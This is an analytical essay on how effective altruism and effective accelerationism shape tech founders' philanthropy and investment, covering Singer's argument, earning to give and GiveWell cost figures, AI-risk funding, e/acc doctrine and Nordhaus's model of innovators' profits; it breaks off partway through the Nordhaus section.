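# Effective Altruism and Effective Accelerationism as Reasons for Tech Founders' Giving and Investing

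## Two movements and the money of tech founders

Effective altruism (EA) is a project and movement that uses evidence and reasoning to benefit others as much as possible with given resources. Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement that began online in 2022, whose members want companies competing in markets to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. Both have followers among the people who founded or financed large technology companies. Effective altruists urge these people to find out which use of their money does the most good and spend it that way, while effective accelerationists urge them to keep building technology and to invest in others who build it.

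Some founders have followed one piece of advice or the other, or have at least talked as if they did. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funds much of what effective altruists do. Marc Andreessen, an investor, has adopted the e/acc label and backs startups for a living. It is much harder to tell whether founders spend this way because of the ideas, adopt the ideas because they already want to spend this way, or use the ideas to justify the spending afterwards.

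### Where the movements came from

Effective altruism, the older of the two movements, goes back to the Australian philosopher Peter Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), which argued that distance makes no moral difference to the duty to help someone in distress. Writing in the autumn of 2026, Singer recalls in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that less than twenty years earlier he talked to a small group of Oxford students who wanted to put the essay into practice. They looked for the most benefit per pound and found that some charities did hundreds of times more good than others. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill and the trainee doctor Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. It started with 23 members and had more than 10,000 by 2025.

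According to MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, seventeen people chose the name "effective altruism" by vote in December 2011, while they were founding the Centre for Effective Altruism. He defines effective altruism as working out how to do the most good "with a given unit of resources" and then acting on the answer. He provisionally takes "good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally.

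MacAskill's definition of effective altruism concerns how to use a given unit of resources. It includes no duty to give a particular share, partly because 80 per cent of the movement's leaders in a 2015 survey wanted no such clause. On this definition, a billionaire who spends 1 per cent of a fortune with great care is practising effective altruism with that 1 per cent, and the definition sets no requirement for the other 99 per cent. But many ordinary members feel a stronger obligation. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 members, 56.5 per cent saw EA more as a duty or obligation than as an opportunity.

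Early on, effective altruists steered able graduates into high-paying careers in finance and consulting so that they could donate much of their income, a strategy called earning to give. Its value depends on counterfactual impact, the difference an act makes compared with what would have happened without it. A donor who pays for a clinic that the government would have built anyway has almost no counterfactual impact. Part of the movement then shifted its focus from poverty to the distant future. Longtermism is the view that positively affecting the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists worry most about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, and many of them consider AI the greatest such risk.

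That worry provoked the second movement. In May 2022 a Twitter account called "Beff Jezos" announced effective accelerationism. According to *Tech Strikes Back*, a New Atlantis article by Nadia Asparouhova, a writer who studies tech subcultures, the account's owner admitted that the announcement was partly a joke, and the name was a jab at EA. The owner was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. In an online discussion, preserved as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he recalled that the movement's founders bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from causing harm. Writing as Beff, Verdon set out some of the movement's doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022. He argued that competing firms find good uses for a new technology better than any central authority, and that heavy regulation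 slows civilisation down. He contrasted this view with that of the "anti-AGI factions of EA". AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do most of the mental work that people do.

E/acc began as a joke but attracted wealthy people. By the time Forbes profiled the BasedBeffJezos account in *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023), Andreessen was calling it a "patron saint of techno-optimism", and several dozen prominent people in Silicon Valley had begun to align themselves with the movement. E/acc developed without the pledges, charity evaluators and grantmakers that EA has. Founders mostly show allegiance to it by posting and investing, which makes their support harder to trace in financial records.

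Press coverage set the two labels against each other in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within a week. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) traced the dispute to how fast Altman was commercialising AI. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* described a split between "doomers" influenced by EA and "boomers" who favoured e/acc, though Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* attributes that framing to the media.

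EA has since gained a more powerful opponent, the Trump administration. In September 2026, official US Department of Defense accounts posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Yáñez-Richards, 2026, *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*), and the administration attacked the movement for spreading AI "doom" (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). A founder who disowns the EA label today may therefore have reasons that have little to do with whether he still holds its ideas.

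### The people

- Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.
- Dario Amodei left OpenAI to co-found a rival, Anthropic, and runs it.
- Sam Bankman-Fried built the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of EA's most visible donors. FTX went bankrupt in 2022, and a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison.
- Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are among EA's largest donors, through their foundation Good Ventures and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.
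- Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and wrote the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023).
- Guillaume Verdon, alias Beff Jezos, co-founded both e/acc and Extropic, a company that designs chips for AI.
- Elon Musk runs SpaceX and co-founded OpenAI. He called MacAskill's 2022 book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy" but never joined the movement.
- Jeff Bezos founded Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin. His link to e/acc is mainly that Verdon's pseudonym parodies his name.

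### What a founder can do with the money

In *Idea machines*, Asparouhova writes that an ideology usually attracts a community, the community then settles on an agenda, and one or more rich funders pay for it. EA followed that path when Moskovitz and Tuna began funding it in the early 2010s. A funder still has to choose a legal form for the money, which determines who controls it from then on. The rules below are American because most of these fortunes are.

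| Form | Who controls the money afterwards | What the founder keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Gift to a charity | The charity's board, within any conditions the donor attached | A tax deduction, and some influence if the charity hopes for another gift |
| Private foundation | A board that the founder usually appoints and often sits on | Tax benefits, and a large say over grants and investments |
| Donor-advised fund | In law the charity that runs the account; in practice mostly the donor, whose advice it nearly always follows | The whole deduction at once, and no deadline for grants |
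| Investment | The company's managers and board; the investor has whatever votes come with the shares | Ownership, and any profit |
| Political donation | The candidate or committee that receives it | No deduction and no claim on the money, though perhaps a hearing |

Foundations face the strictest rules. A 1969 US law requires them to spend at least 5 per cent of their endowment a year, report publicly and stay largely out of politics. Asparouhova notes that philanthropic funds in tech now commonly operate as limited liability companies instead. The owner of such a company can use the same funds to make grants, buy shares and pay lobbyists, and need not disclose where the money went. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction but sets no deadline for making grants. The donor cannot take the money back, but it may take years to reach anyone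 who needs it.

The Giving Pledge is a public, non-binding promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth. Signing it transfers no money, and a signatory can keep the promise by endowing a foundation that he controls.

Whether an investment can count as a kind of gift depends on appropriability, the share of an innovation's value that the innovator keeps as profit. If a new drug is worth $100 to the world and its maker keeps $5, appropriability is 5 per cent. Other people get the remaining $95 whether or not the investors cared about them. So we can use low appropriability to judge the effects of investing, but not the motives for it.

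Political donations have become the most direct way to back a view about AI. Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas* (2026) reports that a super PAC, a committee that may raise unlimited sums for US elections, had collected more than $75 million to oppose AI regulation, including money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to the other side. Both sides also have a commercial stake in how AI is regulated.

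### Cause, selection or justification

Verdon himself believes that ideas drive spending. In an interview, AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, he said that "memes are upstream of capital and technology", meaning that culture shapes what people buy and vote for, and therefore what gets built. On this cause reading, a founder who meets the idea should start funding things that neither his business nor his earlier tastes would have led him to, and should keep funding them when the label becomes embarrassing. Tuna is a promising example. According to Asparouhova, Tuna had recently read Singer's book *The Life You Can Save* when she and Moskovitz met Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the couple's involvement in EA followed. This order of events fits the cause reading, but a person with billions to give away may pick up a book on giving because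 she is already looking for a method. Verdon's case is even less clear, since he was starting an AI chip company at about the time he was telling everyone to speed up AI.

Andreessen better fits the selection explanation, in which people adopt an idea because it suits what they already want to do. He published "Why Software Is Eating the World" in 2011 and "It's Time to Build" in 2020, so e/acc cannot have made him enthusiastic about startups, though it may have given him allies and a slogan. Asparouhova thinks his "builder" ideology exists independently of his job as an investor, which would make it a real conviction that predates e/acc. If selection is the main explanation, a founder's spending should look much the same before and after he adopts the label, and similar founders who never adopted it should spend in similar ways.

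Critics mostly favour the third possibility, justification. They accuse the ideas of legitimation, or making wealth or power seem deserved or acceptable to others. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) describes longtermist EA as close to a "moral permission structure" for getting rich, but allows that this is untrue of many adherents. Scharpf (2026) makes the accusation in the title *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*. Molly White had already extended it to both movements in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, where she calls them a "thin philosophical veneer" over the industry's old impulses. Some accelerationists openly claim that such wealth or power is deserved. Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, reported Verdon's view that the two billionaires have earned the right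 to shape that future.

These are opinion pieces and a remark to a reporter, so they show that some people use the ideas this way, or suspect others of it, but not how often. If founders use the ideas as a justification, we should expect them to start talking about the ideas after they get rich or are attacked for their wealth, to promise much more than they pay, and to change the label to suit their audience.

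A single founder can fit more than one reading. An idea might redirect money he was going to give away anyway without changing the total, which is roughly what one would expect from MacAskill's definition. An idea can also affect giving when the motive is cynical. Someone who defends a fortune by promising to give it away has to pay out something eventually or lose the defence, and the charity can spend that money whatever the motive.

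### How far each kind of evidence reaches

The arguments come first because they determine what counts as following the idea. If EA's premises supported only funding malaria nets, a founder who cited them as a reason to buy shares in an AI company would be misusing them. But an argument can be sound without having influenced anyone.

Founders' statements are useful mainly for showing when they said something and to whom. They are weak evidence of motive, since a sincere convert and a careful publicist will often say the same thing, but they are stronger evidence when the speaker lost something by making them. A case study of one founder can also show the order of events in that person's life. One good case is enough to refute the claim that ideas never move money, but journalists choose cases for their drama, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often ideas do.

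Financial records are the best check on founders' statements. A foundation's public tax return lists its grant recipients and the amounts. A charity that runs a donor-advised fund does not have to disclose which donor's account paid for a grant, and a limited liability company does not have to disclose its gifts at all, so a founder with no recorded gifts may have given nothing or may have given privately. Even complete records do not show why a founder spent the money. They become evidence of motive when compared with the dates of the founder's statements and with the spending of comparable founders who held other views.

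Surveys reach many people, but they depend on self-report and on who answers. MacAskill warns that the 2017 survey of effective altruists was open to anyone, which makes its figures suggestive at best. Billionaires are also a tiny group in any sample. Text studies, in which researchers classify the language of pledge letters or speeches, can show how the rich present themselves in public, but not what they did with their money.

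Only an experiment isolates the effect of an idea. A researcher randomly chooses who reads an argument, then compares what readers and non-readers give. But participants usually decide about a few dollars, with no company or reputation at stake and no advisers involved. Giving What We Can once ran a rough test in which it told some people that pledging 10 per cent of their income was an obligation and others that it was an opportunity. It found the opportunity framing much more effective, though MacAskill calls this evidence anecdotal. The result suggests that framing can change whether people commit money, at least among those already willing to listen to such a pitch.

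## The effective altruist case for earning and giving

The obligation pitch that Giving What We Can tried out comes from Singer. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, asked what people in rich countries owed to nine million destitute refugees from East Bengal. His answer was, roughly, whatever they were spending on things they did not need. The argument goes like this:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
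2. If we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it.
3. Money sent to a competent relief organisation prevents some of this suffering and death.
4. So we ought to send the money, and it is wrong to spend it on luxuries instead.

Step 2 is the strong form of the principle, which requires a donor to keep giving until the next pound would cause him and his dependants as much suffering as it relieved. Singer thought even a weaker form would upset ordinary morality. It requires us to prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without giving up anything morally significant. His example is a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in and save the child, because muddy clothes are insignificant next to a death.

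The principle applies regardless of distance or how many other people could help. Singer considers the reply that he need only give £5, because the refugees would have enough if everyone in his position gave that much. That would be right if everyone else were giving £5, but they aren't, so a larger gift from him prevents more suffering.

The *Study Guide* to the essay on utilitarianism.net lists three standard objections: salience, emergencies and repeatability. The child in the pond moves us more than a distant stranger does, though Singer would say that this explains our feelings without changing our duty. Drownings are rare, so a duty to help in emergencies demands little, while poverty is constant. A person who passed a drowning child every few minutes could not rescue each one and still have a life.

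Repeatability seems the best of these objections for someone on an ordinary salary and the worst for a billionaire. A founder worth $1 billion who gave away $980 million would still have $20 million, and it is hard to name anything morally significant his family would lose. He could reply, as accelerationists do, that the money already does more good in his company. But if Singer is right, the founder can't justify keeping the money just by saying it is his.

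Singer also thought that what people are willing to give depends heavily on what those around them give and expect. Where a rich man who gives 5 per cent of his income is considered very generous, a proposal to give half sounds absurd. If he was right, the effect of EA ideas should show up more in circles of founders who know one another than in founders who adopt them alone.

### Choosing where the money goes

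Singer's principle is mostly about how much to give, while MacAskill's definition of effective altruism is only about how to use what is given. Because that definition counts everyone's wellbeing equally, the donor has to compare a school in California with a clinic in Burkina Faso, and both with research on preventing pandemics. The definition does not require anyone to do harm for a larger good, so a person can accept it and still hold that theft is wrong, however many malaria nets the stolen money would buy.

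To make such comparisons, effective altruists rank causes. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, studied the movement through documents and interviews, and describe the usual criteria as importance (often called scale), tractability and neglectedness. Effective altruists often write these as a product:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

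The three factors are, in order, scale, tractability and neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done by one more dollar.

A gift's expected benefit depends heavily on how neglected the problem is. If the world spends $10 billion a year on one problem and $100 million on another, an extra $1 million raises spending on the first by 0.01 per cent and on the second by 1 per cent. The first problem then has to be a hundred times larger, or a hundred times easier to solve, for the gift to do as much good there. Donors who follow the formula therefore tend to choose problems that few others fund, and there is often little evidence about these problems.

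The numbers can also be wrong when there is evidence behind them. Taillandier and colleagues recount that Giving What We Can had to lower its 2009 estimate for deworming pills, then a favourite EA programme, after a review found significant errors in the underlying data. One effective altruist told them that the movement had come to expect its numbers to be "less firm than they initially seemed".

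### Earning to give and the replacement worker

*Earning to give*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, defines the strategy as taking a higher-paying job than one otherwise would and donating much of the extra income, typically 20 to 50 per cent of the whole salary. Donors must believe that the job is morally neutral or positive, and they give to organisations they think are highly effective and short of funds. The idea is older than EA. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, told his followers to gain, save and give all they could, and Friedrich Engels worked in textile management partly to support Karl Marx.

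80,000 Hours describes a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and volunteers for minimum-wage work at a charity. If he instead worked an extra hour as a lawyer and donated the fee, he could pay for 100 people to do that work.

The less intuitive part of the case is replaceability. When a good charity hires someone, it usually turns down another candidate who would have done the job nearly as well. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Earning to give* draws on a 2014 paper by MacAskill for the claim that a charity worker usually achieves only marginally more than his replacement would have. The same reasoning applies to jobs at a bank or a software company. If someone else would have taken the lucrative job and had the same good and bad effects, the difference a person makes by taking it is mostly the donations, since the other person would probably have kept the money.

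MacAskill argued in 2014 that large enough donations might justify a morally controversial career, because refusing the job would prevent little harm. 80,000 Hours now rejects that conclusion.

Jeff Kaufman is the movement's standard example. He earned to give from 2009 to 2022, mostly as a Google engineer, and he and his wife gave away $2.1 million, donating half of their pre-tax income for most of that time. In *AMA earning to give*, a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, Kaufman says the donations also helped him bargain. He doubts that he could have called $400,000 inadequate pay with a straight face if the money had been only for himself. Kaufman was sincere, and his case is some evidence for both the cause reading and the justification reading, because the idea led him to give away a great deal of money and also made it easier for him to ask for more. He was also unusual, since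 a former colleague reported in the same discussion that fewer than 30 people took part in effective altruists' yearly donation drive at Google, and most gave 5 to 10 per cent.

### A worked example

Ignoring tax, 80,000 Hours compares an engineer who earns $250,000 and donates $125,000 with the head of a charity who earns $65,000 and donates nothing. The donation would pay the salaries of almost two such charity heads. It could instead fund the programmes in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (last updated in September 2025), which lists average costs per life saved for grants made from 2022 to 2024.

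| Programme | Estimated cost per life saved | Lives saved by $125,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 36 |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $4,000 | 31 |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccines | $4,500 | 28 |
| Malaria nets | $5,500 | 23 |

A net costs only about $6, but the cost per life saved is far higher because most people who receive a net would have survived without it. Even in the least favourable row, the engineer saves about 230 people in ten years, most of them young children.

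If the person Google would have hired instead would give $5,000 a year to equally good charities, the engineer's counterfactual donation falls to $120,000, or about 22 lives a year. If that person was also earning to give and would have donated half, it falls to zero. If the charity would save 100 lives a year with the engineer in charge and 90 under the next-best candidate, he would add 10 lives a year there, compared with 22 at Google in the first case, so he should stay at Google. If the next-best candidate would save only 70, he should take the charity job. The decision depends on how someone who never got the job would have performed, which nobody can observe. 80,000 Hours suggests asking the charity whether it would rather have the person or the money. This seems like the best available test, though the charity may answer out of politeness.

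Replacement is also rarely one for one. A good applicant who takes a job pushes someone else into another job, and after these moves the industry usually has slightly more people than it would have had. The assumption of replacement is even weaker for founders. Someone else would probably have built some online shop or some crypto exchange, but maybe later and in a different way, so a founder is responsible for much more of what his company does than an employee is.

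Whether someone else would have taken the job matters a lot if the work does harm. If a job causes 40 deaths a year and the next candidate would certainly have taken it and done the same, the engineer causes no additional deaths, and the 23 lives saved by the engineer's donations count in full. If there was an even chance that the post would have stayed empty, the expected harm is 20 deaths, which cancels nearly all of that good. 80,000 Hours advises people not to do this calculation at all, partly because indirect harms are hard to see, and tells readers who think they are the exception that they almost certainly aren't.

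Dividing a gift by $5,500 also assumes that the next dollar does as much good as the average one. GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) uses an invented example to show why it may not. The first $1 million buys nets for the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000. Real grants vary about as much. In March 2024 GiveWell funded the same malaria medicine at around $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo.

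GiveWell also shifts its own funding in response to other people's gifts, so $50 given for vitamin A may free $50 of GiveWell's money for nets. These corrections are small for an engineer. But a founder's gift can be big enough to use up the cheap opportunities, so $1 billion would probably save well under the 180,000 lives that simple division gives. GiveWell reports directing $427 million in 2025 and expects to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026. It also expects its grants to become less cost-effective over time.

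### Betting with charitable money

A person who earns for himself has good reason to avoid big gambles, since a second $10 million would improve his life much less than the first. A donor has less reason to avoid them, because if the second $10 million buys nearly as many bed nets as the first, he should be close to risk-neutral, caring about the expected total and very little about the spread. This favours starting a company over taking a salary, because founders' average returns can be high even though most of them end up with little.

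Kaufman did this calculation in 2011, when he considered applying to Y Combinator, an investor in very young companies. He used an estimate that a founder who got in could expect $5.8 million on average, but decided against applying because he was not willing to devote his life to the work. 80,000 Hours grants that one very rich donor could do more good than everyone else who earns to give combined. But it is unsure how strongly to recommend trying to become one, mainly because a person with a fortune to protect will be tempted to act unethically. It now cites Sam Bankman-Fried, whom it once promoted, as a warning. It advises ambitious earners to find advisers who will stand up to them, set up formal corporate governance, and plan in advance to share control over how the money is given away.

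The risk-neutral argument applies less widely than it seems to. It assumes that the returns to giving fall slowly, which is doubtful for billions. It also assumes that the donor is one of many whose gains and losses average out, but a movement that gets most of its money from one fortune will fail if that fortune is lost. And it covers only losses that the donor himself bears, so it doesn't justify gambling with customers' deposits, whatever he plans to do with the winnings.

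Keeping company shares to give more later is also a bet. Kaufman sold his Google shares as soon as he received them, because his future pay already depended on Google. Founders who keep their shares do the opposite, often with nearly everything they own.

### From malaria nets to AI safety

Longtermism changes how effective altruists rank causes, mainly because of scale. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, while human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. If future people count as much as present ones, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh any health programme. Work on reducing that risk also scored well on neglectedness, because few donors funded it when the movement turned to it.

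The argument doesn't depend on counting future people. Suppose $1 billion of safety research lowered the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that would save an expected 820,000 lives at about $1,200 each, less than it costs to save a life with bed nets. MacAskill (2025) similarly writes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that longtermism is "not all that cruxy", because AI will change the world so soon that ordinary concern for the next generations is enough.

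But the one in ten thousand is invented, and every estimate of this kind includes an invented number. Many high-quality studies support the estimate for nets, while no trial can measure whether a research grant reduces the risk of extinction, let alone by how much. One effective altruist whom Taillandier and colleagues interviewed conceded that malaria charities did not have the highest expected value, but gave to them anyway because the very large expected values were "kind of like magic numbers". That position seems reasonable, and so does the reply that refusing to guess amounts to guessing zero.

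The movement's money has shifted towards AI less than its attention has. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) adds that sum to the more than $1 billion the funder had already committed to GiveWell's recommendations. Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker has in effect split their fortune between the two views, which makes sense for a donor who is unsure which is right and would run into diminishing returns in either cause.

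### Founding an AI company as altruism

Replaceability is also an argument for building AI despite believing it could end humanity. If several firms will build very powerful AI whatever altruists do, staying out won't prevent it, and an altruist's counterfactual impact comes from influencing how it gets built.

One way to affect how AI is developed is to buy influence. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and Holden Karnofsky took a seat on its board. Another way is to run a safer competitor, as Anthropic's founders say they are doing. A company with models as strong as anyone's can study the dangers in the systems where they first appear, adopt safety practices that its rivals might copy, and speak to governments as an insider.

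MacAskill expected in October 2025 that rising AI valuations would leave hundreds of people with "very substantial amounts to donate", billions of dollars in all. Some effective altruists also make an argument they call mission hedging. They argue that shares in AI companies pay off most if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work most needs money.

The most important objection effective altruists have raised to this case is that the replaceability premise may be false. I think the objection is decisive if it holds.

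A new company with a good reputation attracts capital and talented people who might otherwise have stayed out of the field, and its rivals speed up in response. In that case the altruist has helped bring the danger closer. Whether this harm outweighs the gain in safety depends on how much one more company speeds up the field, which nobody has measured well.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI may have done some good early on, but it didn't give the donors lasting control. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within a week. When the company later planned to convert to a for-profit, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum urged Open Philanthropy to sue, and others asked what the legal case would be.

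Money can also change the judgement of people who are supposed to exercise influence. MacAskill notes that some employers now pay new safety researchers about $1 million a year, including shares. He also cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who gave up much of his family's wealth to be able to speak freely, which few people will do. An employee or founder whose wealth is in AI shares has a strong incentive to believe that his company makes the world safer, a belief that is very hard to check from the inside.

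Mission hedging works better for a passive investor than for a founder. Someone who buys a few shares on the stock market hardly affects how fast the company moves, so the hedge adds little risk. A founder creates the risk he is hedging against, and in the worst case nobody will be left to spend the money.

80,000 Hours recommends earning to give only in work that is neutral or positive before counting the donations. Under this rule, a founder who thinks AI might kill everyone can't defend his AI company by pointing to what he will give away. He has to show that the company's work is itself neutral or positive.

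### How the advice has changed

Kaufman recalls that important work was badly short of money in the movement's early years, so earning to give was a sensible default. Moskovitz and Tuna's billions changed that, and he thinks effective altruists were slow to adjust. 80,000 Hours was saying by 2015 that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. Kaufman believes the movement then overcorrected, especially when FTX money was available, and has since returned to treating earning to give as one good option among several.

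80,000 Hours last updated its main article on earning to give in March 2023, four months after FTX collapsed, according to its *Topic archive*. The article says that earning to give is not typically the best way to have an impact, but that it suits people who fit a high-paying job well and know of no better option. It also suits those who are very unsure which problem matters most, since a donor can switch causes more easily than a specialist can. The article recommends using the donations one could make as a baseline for judging other careers.

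Since then the organisation has turned almost wholly to AI. In 2025 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people work on the transition to AGI, which it thought companies could plausibly develop by 2030. 80,000 Hours (2026) names power-seeking AI systems, extreme concentration of power and AI-enabled biological risks as the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". It lists two methods, which are explaining why and how to work on AI and helping people find jobs doing so. In its *Half-year update*, 80,000 Hours promised two new chapters on AI in the 2026 edition of its career guide.

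In his October 2025 essay, MacAskill treats people who know how to use money well as scarcer than money, and he guesses that work on existential risk needs labour more than capital. He expects this to change as AI systems become able to do the work, because a donor could then hire as much AI labour as he could pay for. That would make a fortune more useful later than it is now, a conclusion that suits anyone who would rather not sell his shares yet.

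In *New interview with Will MacAskill*, from the end of 2025, MacAskill said people should be more ambitious about earning to give, because the problems are enormous and individuals can fund things that very large donors can't. He also said the answer to such questions is "almost always yes" because people are hardly ever ambitious enough, so this is a rather weak endorsement of earning to give over other strategies. In a talk in San Francisco in early 2026, he estimated that giving to highly effective organisations had grown by about 40 per cent in a year, to nearly $2 billion. A single AI founder who gave away $3 billion in a year would more than double that total.

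## The accelerationist case that building companies is philanthropy

Effective accelerationists would advise a founder with $3 billion to spare to keep it invested in companies. Verdon and his co-founders argue from physics that the universe favours growth and that a civilisation grows through its companies. Andreessen argues from economics that nearly all the value companies create goes to other people, so building one is already a kind of giving. Founders who agree with him mostly use the economic argument, for which Andreessen gave a figure that anyone can check.

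### Growth as a law of nature

The founding notes that Verdon wrote as Beff, with a co-founder who uses the name bayeslord, begin with "dissipative adaptation", a theory the two take from the physicist Jeremy England. When energy flows through matter, the matter can rearrange itself into forms that capture more of that energy and turn it into waste heat. Verdon and bayeslord build on this in four steps:

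1. The universe makes futures in which matter captures more energy exponentially more likely than other futures.
2. Living things capture energy and copy themselves, and intelligence helps them find more of it.
3. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many people. Under capitalism, resources flow to the ones that are useful to civilisation as a whole.
4. Capitalism is therefore itself a form of intelligence, and people should speed it up instead of trying to steer it.

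They call this following the "will of the universe". They also borrow a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, which links how fast a population's average fitness rises to how much fitness varies within it. They use it to argue against heavy regulation, which they think makes companies more alike and so slows adaptation. They profess "no particular allegiance" to biological life, so they would be content for machines to carry on the growth.

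Mother Jones (2024) accuses e/acc of the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of concluding that something is good because it is natural. A reader commenting on e/acc's founding notes made the same point with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. This objection seems right. Even someone who accepts all the physics has no reason to prefer companies to charities, because a child who survives malaria will also grow up, work and use energy.

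### The techno-capital machine

Verdon and bayeslord credit Nick Land, a philosopher who worked at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Land wrote that capitalism was accelerating the world towards destruction, and he welcomed this. In 2023 he posted "I like e/acc".

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but uses it optimistically. He argues that new technology lowers prices, which leaves people with money to spend on other things. Entrepreneurs invent more things to sell them, and competition lowers prices again. He expects this spiral to continue forever because he thinks human wants have no limit. Land had little interest in whether people would survive the process, but Andreessen insists that the machine "works for us".

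Seeing companies as organisms in this machine helps explain why Verdon dislikes charity. "Giving money to charity is a waste," he wrote in a post that Mother Jones quotes, arguing that a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a corporation does. He told his followers to invest in inspiring startups instead. A company with a good product earns back what it spends and can spend it again, while a charity has to ask for new gifts every year.

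But Verdon compares organisations and leaves out the people they serve. Giving is a waste only if what matters is whether the organisation grows. A charity that gives away a $6 malaria net gets nothing back, so it records only a loss. A child who survives because of the net may work for forty years, but the growth from that work happens outside the charity. Many startups do not sustain themselves either.

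Some of the hostility to giving is about feelings such as guilt. In an online discussion from early 2023, preserved on diyhpl.us, bayeslord attributed the felt duty to "give back" to Protestant guilt and said it was no fun to live that way. Andreessen answered that it was what Nietzsche called slave morality. In the same conversation, Andreessen said he wasn't sure he was a full effective accelerationist. He already believed that the world needed much faster material progress and asked whether that was e/acc, and Verdon replied, "Nailed it."

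### Fifty to one

Seven months later Andreessen published the manifesto. He argues that markets make people useful to strangers without requiring them to be kind. He quotes Adam Smith on the butcher and the baker, who feed us out of self-interest, and the economist David Friedman's remark that only love, money or force gets people to do things for others. He concludes that since "love doesn't scale", an economy has to run on money.

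He then cites the economist William Nordhaus for the claim that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its economic value, while society gets the other 98 per cent. He concludes that technological innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". His list of the "patron saints" of techno-optimism includes Nordhaus, Land, Verdon (under his pseudonym) and bayeslord.

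Axios' *Silicon Valley's perversion of philanthropy* (2023) objected that Andreessen had redefined philanthropy so that people become more philanthropic the more money they make, even if they give none away. The manifesto does imply this, though Andreessen could answer that he is describing what innovation does for other people and does not care whether it is called philanthropy. It therefore matters more whether Nordhaus's figure can support Andreessen's conclusion.

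### How Nordhaus got his figure

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) examines how much of the gain from new technology goes to innovators. He defines Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, as profits above the normal return to investment and risk-taking.

He starts with an industry in which every firm has the same cost, $C_0$, and competition has pushed the price down to that cost. An inventor then finds a way to make the product for $C_1$. If she can keep a fraction $\alpha$ of the saving, she charges

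$$P_1 = C_1 + \alpha\,(C_0 - C_1)$$

Suppose the product used to cost $100 to make and now costs $90, and $\alpha$ is 7 per cent. The new price is $90.70. Buyers save $9.30 on each unit and the inventor makes 70 cents.

Her advantage fades as patents expire, competitors copy her and somebody invents something better. Nordhaus assumes that her share shrinks at a constant rate $\lambda$ per year, to $\alpha e^{-\lambda\theta}$ after $\theta$ years. If $\lambda$ is 20 per cent, the 70 cents falls to about 26 cents after five years and 9 cents after ten, and buyers get the rest of the $10.

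In a real economy innovations keep arriving, so new ones add to profits while the profits from old ones fade. If productivity grows at a steady rate $h$, the two effects balance at a profit margin of

$$\mu^* = \frac{\alpha h}{\lambda - h}$$

With $\alpha$ at 7 per cent, $\lambda$ at 20 per cent and productivity growing by 1.3 per cent a year, the margin is about 0.5 per cent, so an economy can innovate steadily and earn hardly any profit from it.

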